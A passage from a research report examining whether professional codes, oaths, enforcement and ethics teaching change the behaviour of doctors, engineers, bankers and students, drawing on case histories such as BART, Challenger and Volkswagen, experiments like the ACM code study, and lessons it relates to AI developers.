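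Doctors who had studied under a gift restriction had 56 per cent lower odds of choosing a new stimulant over older ones, and 75 per cent lower odds of choosing a new antipsychotic. Their odds of choosing a new antidepressant were not significantly different. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction in odds for the antipsychotic could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 93 per cent.

These doctors had already left medical school, so its rules no longer bound them. King's study is therefore some of the best evidence that a rule can form habits, and perhaps values, that outlast it. But graduates of strict schools may also have later trained at strict hospitals, which would produce the same pattern. And the 14 schools acted before the students began to award grades, so the study is stronger evidence that the policies worked than that the campaign did.

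Between 2006 and 2011, 19 teaching hospitals restricted visits from drug companies' sales representatives. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) compared 2,126 practising doctors at these hospitals with 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere, before and after the change. The market share of promoted drugs fell by 1.67 percentage points from 19.3 per cent, a relative drop of about 9 per cent. Drugs that companies weren't promoting gained 0.84 points.

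Prescribing changed significantly at eight of the eleven hospitals with the strictest policies, which included penalties for breaking them, but at only one of the other eight. The hospitals chose their own policies, so the strict ones may also have had staff who were more willing to change. Still, doctors at the strict hospitals didn't have to turn salesmen away themselves, because the hospital had already done so.

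The gifts continue outside such hospitals. *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type* (Sayed, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that 57 per cent of American doctors received a payment from industry between 2013 and 2022, for a total of about $12 billion. Companies had to publish these payments throughout that period.

### Tests that patients don't need

Choosing Wisely was a campaign by doctors to persuade other doctors, and it carried no penalties. The ABIM Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the board that certifies American internists, launched it in April 2012. Nine specialist societies each published a list of five tests or treatments that doctors and patients should question, such as brain scans for an ordinary headache. More than 80 societies eventually joined and published over 600 recommendations.

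Most doctors already agreed with the aim. In a survey of 600 doctors that the foundation commissioned in 2014, 73 per cent called unnecessary tests a serious problem. But 53 per cent said they would order a test they considered unnecessary if a patient insisted. A doctor who refuses has to spend time explaining why, may lose a fee, and could face a lawsuit if the patient turns out to be ill.

*Early Trends Among Seven Recommendations From the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Rosenberg, Agiro and colleagues, 2015) examined insurance claims covering about 25 million people. The share of patients with simple headaches who had scans fell from 14.9 to 13.4 per cent, and the share of people without heart trouble who had heart scans fell from 10.8 to 9.7 per cent. Of the other five discouraged practices in the study, two became more common and three barely changed. The study had no comparison group, so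 even the two clear declines might have happened without the campaign.

Colla and Mainor's *Choosing Wisely Campaign* (2017) reports that only 21 per cent of doctors knew of the campaign in 2014 and 25 per cent in 2017. *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services* (Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues, 2021) reviews 131 evaluations. Projects that actively applied the recommendations, such as by changing the software doctors use to order tests, achieved their aim about two-thirds of the time. Those that only passed the recommendations on succeeded about one time in eight. Both rates are probably too high because hospitals are more likely to publish their successes, but that wouldn't easily explain such a large gap.

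Payment rules had a much larger effect than Choosing Wisely's advice. *Comparison of Payment Changes and Choosing Wisely Recommendations for Use of Low-Value Laboratory Tests* (Henderson, Bouck and colleagues, 2020) examined blood tests for vitamin D, which most healthy people don't need. When Ontario's public insurer stopped paying for the tests except in patients with certain conditions, testing fell by about 93 per cent. Choosing Wisely's advice against the same test reduced testing by roughly 5 to 14 per cent, depending on the health system.

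The ABIM Foundation ended the American campaign in 2023, but sister campaigns continue in Canada and elsewhere. The small reductions may outlast it, especially where hospitals built the advice into their software.

### Why some rules held

Some doctors failed to follow their codes because they didn't know the rules. But knowing a rule, or even agreeing with it, was often not enough. Psychologists argued about interrogations for a decade, and their 2008 vote against the policy didn't change it. Needless tests continued even though most doctors already disapproved of them.

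How hard it was to obey the code, and who bore the burden, seem to have mattered more. An anaesthesiologist could refuse Missouri's request by ignoring a letter. Doctors at a hospital with strict rules lost their free lunches, but so did their colleagues, and the drug companies bore most of the financial loss. A doctor who refuses to order a scan has to face an unhappy patient alone, and may have to refuse another patient the next day.

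Gatekeepers could change what practitioners did when they could observe it and nobody could overrule them. A hospital can see who visits its wards, and Ontario's insurer sees every bill. The anaesthesiology board had a severe penalty but couldn't apply it because Missouri had hidden the practitioner's name, and Missouri's legislature could forbid the state licensing board to act. The Pentagon was in a weaker position than Missouri because its psychologists held licences from many states and would need them after leaving the military. That is probably why a professional association could influence a general but not a prison warden.

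## Did the engineers' duty to public safety change engineering?

Most engineers work for a company or a government agency, so the person pressing them to cut corners is often their boss. AI developers are in much the same position, which makes engineering a closer precedent than medicine. American engineers now have a rule that public safety comes first in such conflicts. Civil engineers rejected a version of this rule in 1877 and adopted it in 1976.

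### Codes that put the employer first

In 1877, Gabriel Leverich, secretary of the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), proposed a resolution that would have called it unprofessional for engineers to stay in a job where their employers overruled them on matters of "serious risk to property and life". Hoke (2007), ASCE's general counsel, reports that the board thought the resolution unnecessary at best and insulting at worst, because no respectable engineer would put business before the public's welfare. American medical researchers later dismissed the Nuremberg Code for much the same reason.

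By the 1910s engineers wanted codes, partly to match the standing of doctors and lawyers. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) reproduces the one the American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted in 1912. Under that code, the engineer's "first professional obligation" was to protect the client's or employer's interests. Engineers had to try to fix dangerous defects and point them out to the client or employer, but they also had to keep technical criticism out of the newspapers. An engineer whose employer ignored a warning could do little but resign. The American Society of Civil Engineers' 1914 code did not mention the public. Four of its six rules, including a ban on underbidding, protected engineers from one another.

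Frederick Haynes Newell, who ran the federal irrigation service until the government dismissed him in 1914, tried to take control of the profession from the men who wrote these codes. Layton, in *Frederick Haynes Newell and the Revolt of the Engineers*, describes the four leading national societies as oligarchies, run largely by engineers who had gone into business or become corporate executives. At ASCE, a committee controlled by the board nominated one candidate for each office. Most civil engineers couldn't vote, because voting required full membership, which was only open to engineers in charge of works.

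Newell tried to unite the smaller local societies, then took over the American Association of Engineers, which appealed to angry, badly paid young engineers. Its membership rose from 2,300 in January 1919 to 20,000 in September 1920. The older societies set up a rival federation, and Newell's opponents inside the association abolished his post in 1921. Within a few years, the association had only about 5,000 members.

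The revolt failed partly because executives controlled the big societies, but Layton also blames feuds among the reformers and the better pay young engineers got after the war. Newell cared less about public safety than about having engineers plan American society and gain the status that would go with it. Layton's later book, *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971), became a classic, though Kline notes in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies* (2008) that other historians have since revised its interpretation.

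In 1924 the shrinking association adopted a code that made the engineer's duty to public welfare "paramount to all other obligations", but by then it was too weak to make anyone follow the code. The large societies took another fifty years to agree on similar wording.

### From "due regard" to "paramount"

In 1947 the eight major engineering societies accepted a common code, drafted under the Engineers' Council for Professional Development. It required "due regard for the safety of life and health" of the public and of employees. This wording let an engineer consider safety and still decide that something else mattered more. In 1954 the National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers, set up a board to apply the rules to hypothetical cases (NSPE, 2026). In one opinion, the board decided that the safety rule took precedence over all others, and that an engineer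 who had exhausted all appeals inside the company could warn the client and the authorities after telling the employer.

The Council's 1974 revision told engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public", and ASCE adopted nearly the same words in 1976. Hoke (2011) traces ASCE's change to a Justice Department warning in the early 1970s that the society's ban on price competition broke antitrust law. ASCE dropped the ban and reviewed the rest of the code, and its committees noticed that the code did not mention public welfare. Vice President Spiro Agnew's resignation, over kickbacks connected with an engineering contract, added to the pressure. ASCE's disciplinary committee objected that much of the new code was too vague to enforce, but the board was not persuaded.

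ASCE (2014) explains that under the new wording, loyalty to a client can no longer justify neglecting public safety. But Luegenbiehl and Davis observe that engineering societies generally didn't enforce their codes. Engineers who broke one would mostly face a guilty conscience and the disapproval of anyone who found out.

### Licences, and who doesn't need one

A state licence could give the duty more force, because a licensing board can stop an engineer from practising. Wyoming passed the first licensing law in 1907, after its state engineer grew tired of inaccurate maps in applications to irrigate land. *A Study of EAC-ABET Civil Engineering Accreditation Curriculum Requirements and Exemption Provisions* (Swenty and Swenty, 2023) reports that ASCE preferred self-regulation and helped defeat licensing bills in four states between 1909 and 1911. Twenty-seven states had licensing laws by 1933,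 and disasters helped persuade others to pass them.

The worst of these disasters happened on 18 March 1937 at a school in New London, Texas. Odourless gas leaked into the basement, and a spark from an electric sander set it off. The American Oil & Gas Historical Society puts the death toll at 298, most of them children, with dozens more dying later. According to SNAC's *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, many Texans believed poor engineering was partly to blame and pressed for a law to register engineers. Legislators passed one as an emergency measure, and the governor signed it on 28 May (*The Texas Engineering License*, Lessons of the 1937 Texas School Explosion, 2013).

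Texas also began to require gas suppliers to add a strong smell to their gas, and the American Oil & Gas Historical Society notes that other states quickly followed. That rule has probably saved more lives than the licence, because anyone can smell a leak, whatever the engineer who installed the pipes believed about ethics.

Every state licensed engineers by 1950, but most engineers never needed a licence, and only about 30 per cent of practising engineers had one in 1978. From 1940, industrial companies lobbied to exempt their own staff instead of opposing the laws outright. NSPE repeats a common view that industry accepted licensing in return for this "industrial exemption". Swenty and Swenty found that, in January 2023, 38 states exempted manufacturing engineers, 38 exempted people in defence, space or aerospace, and 32 exempted employees of private utilities.

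Defenders of the exemption argue that licensing each engineer would add little because manufacturers are already liable for their products. This argument is fair when applied to compensation, but weaker when an engineer foresees an accident, since the company may prefer to risk the lawsuit. In 1977 the board of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) called for an end to the exemption, according to *Engineering registration and the law* (Fine, 1977). Most states still have the exemption.

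### BART: three engineers who went over their managers' heads

Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) is a rail system around San Francisco whose designers wanted computers to control the trains. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger uses letters, memos and news reports to reconstruct what happened to three of its engineers.

Hjortsvang began warning his superiors about the control system in 1969. He predicted that once the system was fully running, it would fail and stop a train about every three and a half hours. Blankenzee, a programmer, wrote similar memos, and managers warned him not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder worried about how contractors were testing the equipment. Late in 1971 the three took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, who told the press. The board voted ten to two to back its managers. The managers then found out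 who had talked to Helix, and on 3 March 1972 they fired all three engineers without giving written reasons.

On 2 October, three weeks after passenger service began, the control system failed and a train ran past the end of the station at Fremont, injuring several people. Investigations, including one by a panel of distinguished engineers, broadly confirmed the three men's concerns.

The engineers knew of the danger but had no power to delay the opening. Their profession helped them mostly by investigating. Bruder had telephoned the president of the California Society of Professional Engineers before the firings. The society concluded that the three had acted in the public interest, and its report to the state senate led to a legislative inquiry. The society considered going to court for them but never did.

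The local chapter had taken up the case, and the society's leaders even accused it of unethical conduct, because the society's code forbade criticism of other engineers. According to IEICE, a Japanese engineering society, the leaders later withdrew the charge and commended the chapter. In *Ethical professionals without support* (1974), Roy Anderson, who had written the report to the senate, concluded that engineering societies probably couldn't protect members who put the public first.

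IEEE did more, though not until January 1975, when it asked the court hearing the engineers' lawsuit to rule that every engineer's employment contract includes a promise to protect public safety, so that firing an engineer for keeping it would be a breach. BART soon settled, so no judge ruled on IEEE's argument. The engineers, who had sought $885,000, reportedly settled for $75,000. They were short of money and had weakened their case by falsely telling managers that they hadn't been behind Helix's intervention. An IEEE member's statement in ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics* lists three major cases in which the institute supported engineers before 2005. In each, the employer had already fired the engineer.

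The warnings probably did some good. The state's inquiry began from the engineers' complaints, BART fell back on traditional train controls, and the system worked well after BART had spent millions more. But the engineers lost their jobs because of the warnings, and Blankenzee accused BART of discouraging other employers from hiring him.

### Challenger: a veto given up

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, unanimously recommended against launching Challenger the next morning. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between rocket segments, and the erosion had been worst on the coldest launch. The forecast was for near-freezing temperatures, and the engineers had almost no test data below 40°F.

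NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, so the company's engineers did not need to go to the press. According to Luegenbiehl and Davis, who draw on the official inquiry, NASA officials were "appalled" by the recommendation against launching and asked Thiokol to reconsider. Jerald Mason, a senior executive who was also an engineer, told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund, who had opposed the launch, then approved it. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

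The engineers knew the seal might fail. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could kill the crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that repeated flights with damaged O-rings led engineers and managers to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. That helps explain why nobody had grounded the shuttle earlier, but it explains less about the night before the launch, when the engineers did object. They failed because the one engineer whose refusal would have counted reported to Mason, and because Thiokol had made $150 million in profit from its customer, NASA.

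### Volkswagen: engineers who built the fraud

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were developing a diesel car for the American market, but could not meet new limits on nitrogen oxides with a design the company thought would sell. They wrote software that detected when a car was being officially tested and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen put such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

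The Volkswagen engineers knew about the emissions cheating because they had designed the software for it. Volkswagen admitted in its January 2017 plea agreement that some engineers objected in 2006 and that a manager told them to carry on and not get caught. Regulators became suspicious only after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and published the results in 2014. James Liang, an engineer who had helped develop the software, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2017.

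Most of the engineers worked in Germany, so American codes didn't bind them, although the German engineers' association had published ethical principles in 2002. Nitrogen oxides shorten lives, but no one could have named a victim, so these engineers had a much less vivid reason to object than those in the BART and Challenger cases, who could picture a crashed train or a dead astronaut. The official test should have revealed the cars' emissions, but the software was designed to pass it.

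### The ban on competitive bidding

While engineering societies did little to enforce the duty to public safety, one of them, NSPE, enforced a rule against competitive bidding. Its 1964 code forbade members to give a client any price that would allow a comparison between engineers before the client had chosen one. The client was to choose on reputation and then negotiate a fee. If the client insisted on bids, the engineer had to withdraw. The Justice Department sued NSPE in 1972 under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade.

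NSPE admitted the facts and argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public. It said that careful design takes time, and that specifying a wasteful structure is cheaper for an engineer than working out an efficient one. If engineers competed on price, NSPE argued, they would do less work on each design, clients would hire the lowest bidder regardless of skill, and the results would be dangerous.

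The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Read literally, the Sherman Act would outlaw nearly every contract, so courts apply a "rule of reason" and prohibit only unreasonable restraints. NSPE took this to mean that a good enough reason could justify a restraint. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". He replied that under the rule, judges consider only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. They may not consider whether competition itself is good for the public, because Congress has already decided that it is. The safety defence helped to prove the government's case, since a ban could only prevent cheap, careless work by keeping prices up.

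The fact that bad engineering can kill people didn't save the ban either. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and an exception for everything dangerous would leave little of the law in force. All eight justices who took part agreed that the ban was illegal. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, unlike Stevens, left open whether a profession might someday justify a rule by pointing to benefits other than competition.

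The Court also upheld an order barring NSPE from publishing any opinion or guideline implying that competitive bidding is unethical. NSPE objected that this violated its freedom of speech, and Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed on that point. The majority answered that an order against price-fixing also limits what businessmen may say to each other. NSPE could have asked the trial court for permission to adopt a narrower rule against deceptively low bids, but it deleted the ban instead.

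No court ever decided whether bidding makes buildings less safe, because under this reasoning the answer was irrelevant. There was reason to doubt the safety argument, since the ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones, and NSPE had for a time let members bid for work abroad. But Congress evidently saw some merit in choosing engineers by quality first, since a 1972 law requires federal agencies to hire them in much the way NSPE wanted.

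Under that law, a profession can still ask legislators to restrict competition for the sake of safety, and each engineer can refuse to quote a price or take a job that seems dangerous. Clients can ignore price altogether when choosing an engineer. But competitors can't justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. AI companies that want to slow down together face the same problem.

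### Could the law do it all?

A sceptic can attribute most of the safety of American buildings to law rather than ethics. Officials check designs against building codes, many projects need a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings, and owners sue when structures collapse. After two walkways collapsed at a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people, Missouri prosecuted the structural engineers, according to ETHW's *Oral-History*, and two of them lost their licences. Most of this system was in place decades before the large engineering societies called safety "paramount", so the new wording can't have produced it.

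Aviation is better evidence for the sceptic. Thirty-six states exempt engineers at aircraft manufacturers from licensing, yet no American airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger between February 2009 and January 2025. Federal regulators certify each design, and independent investigators study every serious accident. An industry can evidently become very safe without licensing most of its engineers, if someone else has the power to block unsafe designs.

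The sceptic's view is harder to defend when only the engineer can see the danger. In 1978 William LeMessurier, the structural engineer for the new Citicorp tower in New York, worked out that strong diagonal winds could bring it down. The city had approved the design, and no inspector had noticed a problem. LeMessurier considered keeping quiet, but he told the owners, and welders strengthened the joints at night for weeks. Fear of liability may also have moved him to speak up, since a collapse would have ruined him. But the law could punish him only afterwards, and someone who cared only about his career might have gambled that the storm would never come. He and the owners did mislead the public about the repairs, and the full story came out only in 1995.

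LeMessurier's values seem similar to those of the engineers at BART and Thiokol, who also recognised a danger and objected to it. Probably none of them needed a code to tell them to object, and in one experiment, reading the computing profession's code made no measurable difference to programmers' decisions. LeMessurier had his own firm and a client who would listen, whereas the others needed their managers' consent. A duty to public safety therefore seems to work best when the engineer who feels it can stop the project or reach someone who will.

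Swenty and Swenty go further and call licensing exemptions a significant factor in the Challenger disaster, but they don't show how a licence would have changed the decision. A licence would have given Lund something of his own to lose by signing, and perhaps an excuse to refuse, but it would not have reduced Mason's power.

Massachusetts has since tried this remedy on a small scale. After gas explosions around Lawrence in 2018 killed one person and injured at least 21, the state ended its licensing exemption for engineers working for gas companies. Federal investigators urged every state to end the exemption for utilities and to require a licensed engineer's seal on utilities' drawings. A company that overrules one engineer could still look for another, as Missouri did with its anaesthesiologists, but the second engineer would have to sign the drawings.

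## Do codes, oaths and ethics courses change behavior when they are tested?

In most historical cases, a new code came with a scandal, a lawsuit or a new condition on grants, so its effect is hard to isolate. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing a code to some people, chosen at random, and not to others. They have run this and similar tests on programmers, bankers and students, but have rarely observed what people do at work.

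### Programmers and the ACM code

The experiment closest to AI development, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), tested the ACM's code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as its lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM's code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text.

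Everyone then considered 11 situations, most adapted from questions programmers posted online, and for each chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". In one, a developer could either copy the company's code to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office.

The code made no detectable difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. In a situation resembling Volkswagen's diesel fraud, the published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would write software to cheat a test, as would 21 of the 56 who didn't.

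This is weaker evidence against codes than it looks, because the groups were small and the researchers compared them separately on each situation. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code changed the share choosing an action by at least about 27 percentage points. For the students, the change had to be about 35 points. Reliably detecting a ten-point change would take nearly 400 people in each group. The comparison group had also just read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a code adds to that message.

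The participants were also only saying what they would do, with no deadline or manager to pressure them. A code that doesn't change answers on a questionnaire might do even less in an office, where behaving well is harder. However, a programmer at work can show the code to a manager as a reason to refuse, and a questionnaire doesn't test that use.

Students who knew about a real scandal did answer differently. Nineteen said they had recognised the Volkswagen case, and none of them would write the cheating software, compared with about 12 of the other 44. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 per cent of the time, and McNamara and colleagues suggest that students may learn more about ethics from news stories than from a code. That may be right, but the students were not randomly assigned to know about Volkswagen. Those who follow such news may already be more careful, and anyone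 who recognises the story also knows how it ended. A simple way to settle the matter would be to give the story to half the participants, chosen at random.

### Having a code and enforcing it

In comparisons between workplaces, the important difference seems to be whether the employer enforces its code. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) pooled more than thirty years of research on unethical choices at work and treated having a code and enforcing it as separate variables. After allowing for other features of the workplace, the paper found that having a code made no detectable difference. Employees made fewer unethical choices where employers enforced the code.

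*Good apples in good barrels* (2020) cautions that the result on enforcement comes from a limited number of studies. Many studies in this field also rely on the same employees to report both their company's rules and its conduct, and people in an honest company may be more likely to think that it enforces its rules. The article's own research found that enforcement reduced unethical behavior only among more conscientious people. This fits poorly with the view that enforcement mainly restrains people without scruples. Conscientious people may pay more attention to the rules and to whether anyone enforces them.

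Reviewers disagree about whether unenforced codes work. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a doctoral dissertation that also pooled earlier studies, found that codes themselves improved decisions and behavior, as did enforcement and support from top management. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two in which a code made no significant difference. An unenforced code probably has a small effect that many studies are too small to detect.

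A later review, *What Causes Unethical Behavior?* (Bellé and Cantarelli, 2017), combined 137 experiments, which are better at showing cause and effect. It found that both monitoring and moral reminders reduced unethical behavior. The finding about reminders needs some caution. In one famous study of such reminders, people who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task, but the effect didn't appear when 25 laboratories repeated the experiment for a 2018 report. Another famous study claimed that people reported more honestly if they signed a pledge at the top of a form instead of the bottom. The journal retracted that paper in 2021, after other researchers showed that someone had fabricated data in it.

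### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands has tried moral reminders on its entire banking industry. After the financial crisis, the government required bank board members to take an oath from 2013 and extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. They swear or promise, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central". Loonen and Rutgers point out in *Swearing to be a good banker* that the government had no empirical study suggesting the oath would work.

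Dutch researchers found early on that two-thirds of financial staff who had sworn the oath did not feel bound by it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016). The finance minister replied that oath-breakers could face disciplinary proceedings and have to look for another job.

For *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent trained actors posing as customers to 201 branches of two large Dutch banks. Each "customer" was considering a loan to buy an €8,000 car, but had €12,000 in savings and no plans for it. A widely used Dutch budgeting calculator recommended keeping about €3,800 in reserve, so the customer could afford the car without a loan. The bank would earn more if the customer borrowed.

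The researchers randomly assigned each branch to one of three conversations. In the first, the customer only asked for advice. In the second, the customer began by mentioning the bankers' oath and asking what it was for. In the third, the customer complained that their own bank cared more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests.

All the advisers had sworn to put customers first, but in the plain conversation 46 per cent of them recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. When the customer asked about the oath, 30 per cent did. When the customer asked about clients' interests, 36 per cent did, which was not significantly different from the plain conversation.

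Weitzel and Kirchler infer that mentioning the oath does more than draw attention to customers' interests. Their evidence for this is thin, since each conversation took place with 67 advisers and the gap between 36 and 30 per cent amounts to four people. Even the main effect is uncertain, because a simple calculation from the same figures gives a range from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points.

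The experiment also can't show whether the oath itself did any good, because it had no unsworn advisers for comparison. It tested the effect of a customer mentioning the oath minutes before the adviser had to choose. Such a customer may seem likely to complain. An earlier version of the paper (2021) considers the risk of discipline negligible, because the disciplinary body issued only 59 rulings between 2016 and 2019 for about 87,000 bank employees, or roughly one a year for every 5,900. But advisers may not know how rare discipline is, and the prospect of a complaint to the branch manager could be enough to sway them.

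Ethics training did no better than the unprompted oath. Weitzel and Kirchler describe an earlier study by Harms (2018), who put advisers at a Dutch bank through an ethics programme and then sent them pretend customers with a similar dilemma. The programme had no detectable effect on the advice.

Better evidence on oaths comes from an online game in which participants could earn more by under-reporting their income. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 British and American participants. Ten of the oaths raised honest reporting by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to IESE Insight, the most effective oath referred to the specific behavior, while oaths that appealed to morality or social responsibility had surprisingly little effect. Playing online with strangers for small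 sums is very different from working at a bank or an AI company. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a developer's promise to report every failed safety test would be more effective than a promise to benefit humanity.

### What ethics courses improve

Far more people take ethics courses at university than face discipline from a professional body. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of courses for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (Watts and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 66 studies and concluded that newer courses worked better than older ones.

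These benefits were mostly improvements in test scores. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) points out that Watts and colleagues did not try to assess behavior, because almost all the studies measured something else. Some tested knowledge of professional standards, and others asked about attitudes or had students reason through moral dilemmas. A student can improve on all of these by learning which answers the teacher wants.

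Teaching can still help when the problem is ignorance. Hardly any of the doctors surveyed about executions knew of guidelines on the subject, and an hour's teaching could have fixed that. It wouldn't have helped the engineers at Morton Thiokol, who already knew what was wrong with the rocket.

Computer science departments have begun to put ethics into their technical courses. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into computing classes to teach sessions on problems related to the course material. *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (Horton, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) evaluated similar modules at the University of Toronto and found that students became more interested in ethical questions and more confident about dealing with them. These results again measure stated values, and more confidence is welcome only if students have also become better at noticing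 problems. A department could test that by hiding a privacy flaw in a programming assignment a year later and comparing how many students with and without the ethics modules reported it.

### What students bought for lunch

Schwitzgebel and colleagues did measure conduct. In 2017 they divided 1,332 students in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article against eating factory-farmed meat, discussed it in class for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional film. The other did the same with an article about giving to charity. The researchers then obtained thousands of campus restaurant receipts from the weeks before and after the class for students who paid with their university cards.

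The three researchers disagreed about what they would find. Cokelet and Singer, a philosopher famous for his case against eating animals, expected students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because he had spent years studying how professional ethicists behave. He and Joshua Rust had found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on measures including giving to charity, stealing library books and keeping in touch with their mothers.

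Schwitzgebel was wrong about the students, whose purchases changed in this experiment and in a second one. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports the second experiment and describes a similar trial by economists at Occidental College in Los Angeles. The Riverside figures in the table cover only purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold that excludes most snacks.

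| | Riverside, 2017 | Riverside, 2019 | Occidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the class | Factory farming | Factory farming | Climate and health |
| Students with purchase records, both groups | 495 | 339 | 215 |
| Purchases with meat, before the class | 52% | 51% | 58% |
| Purchases with meat, after the class | 45% | 42% | 54% |
| Comparison group | 52% throughout | No change | About 65–67% throughout |

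In the first experiment, the discussion leaders had volunteered for their topics, and everyone who taught the class on meat was a vegetarian, so students may have been imitating a teacher they liked. The second experiment used teachers with varied diets and showed the film to only half of the classes. Students' opinions shifted about equally with and without the film, though the film may have had some extra effect on what they bought. But the second experiment had a weaker comparison group, made up of students who weren't taking any of the courses.

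One measure in the first experiment showed no effect. Students received $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with plenty of vegan dishes. Only a third used them, and about 10 per cent of the users in each group bought something without meat. With so few users, the margin of error is about six points either way, so this test could easily have missed an effect as large as the one in the receipts.

It is also unclear whether the class worked by changing students' beliefs. Afterwards, 43 per cent of its students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. But students' opinions were only weakly related to their purchases, with a correlation of 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match. Many students seem to have bought slightly less meat, rather than a few becoming vegetarian, possibly because the class had made ham a little less appetising.

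The effect in the first experiment showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students in the second for a year or more, but the pandemic disrupted normal business at the campus restaurants. They report that meat purchases at Occidental had returned to about their old level by the end of the academic year. However, *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (2023), a later paper by the Occidental researchers Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, reports a drop of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the effect at Occidental may have lasted less than a year or more than three.

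Ordering a different lunch is one of the easiest moral changes to make, because the vegetarian dish is at the same counter for a similar price and no manager is pressing the student to order meat. These experiments show that an hour of argument can change what some people do when changing is easy. That is more than Schwitzgebel expected, but an engineer needs much more than that to object to a launch.

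### Losing concern during training

The rest of a professional education may undo what an ethics course achieves. The sociologist Erin Cech followed more than 300 engineering students at four American colleges for *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014). She asked how important they considered professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Their concern for public welfare declined during their studies. Students whose programmes put more emphasis on these subjects tended to care more about them.

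Cech surveyed the same people repeatedly, so she could rule out that concerned students had left and others had taken their place. Her results don't show that engineering courses caused the decline, though, because eighteen-year-olds may rate every noble aim highly when they arrive at college, then become more realistic about all of them. A student who now rates public welfare as "important" instead of "very important" might still make the same decisions as before.

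*Do Clinical Clerks Suffer Ethical Erosion?* (Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis, 1994) surveyed students at six Pennsylvania medical schools who had begun working in hospitals. Of the 665 who replied, 58 per cent said they had done something they considered unethical, and 62 per cent believed they had lost at least some of their ethical principles. Students who had acted badly for fear of a poor evaluation were about twice as likely to report this loss. The pressure came from the senior doctors who graded them and controlled their careers, so any ethics course had to compete with those doctors' influence.

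Only about 36 per cent of the students replied, and those who felt guilty about their conduct may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest. Respondents also had to judge from memory how they had changed, with no earlier record for comparison. A student who feels guilty about misleading a patient has evidently kept the principle against it, even if they report that it has eroded. Some of what students call erosion may be the discovery that hospital work is harder than they expected from their classes.

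Later researchers tried to measure change directly, mostly by testing empathy, which isn't the same as ethics. *The Devil Is in the Third Year* (Hojat and colleagues, 2009) found that medical students' scores on an empathy questionnaire fell in the year they began treating patients. In reply, *Reports of the Decline of Empathy During Medical Education Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Colliver and colleagues, 2010) re-examined 11 studies and found that the average drops were very small on the original scales, and that many students hadn't responded. It also questioned whether students' ratings of their own empathy reveal much about what patients experience. The same doubt applies to surveys that show improvement after an ethics course.

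### How large the effects are, and how long they last

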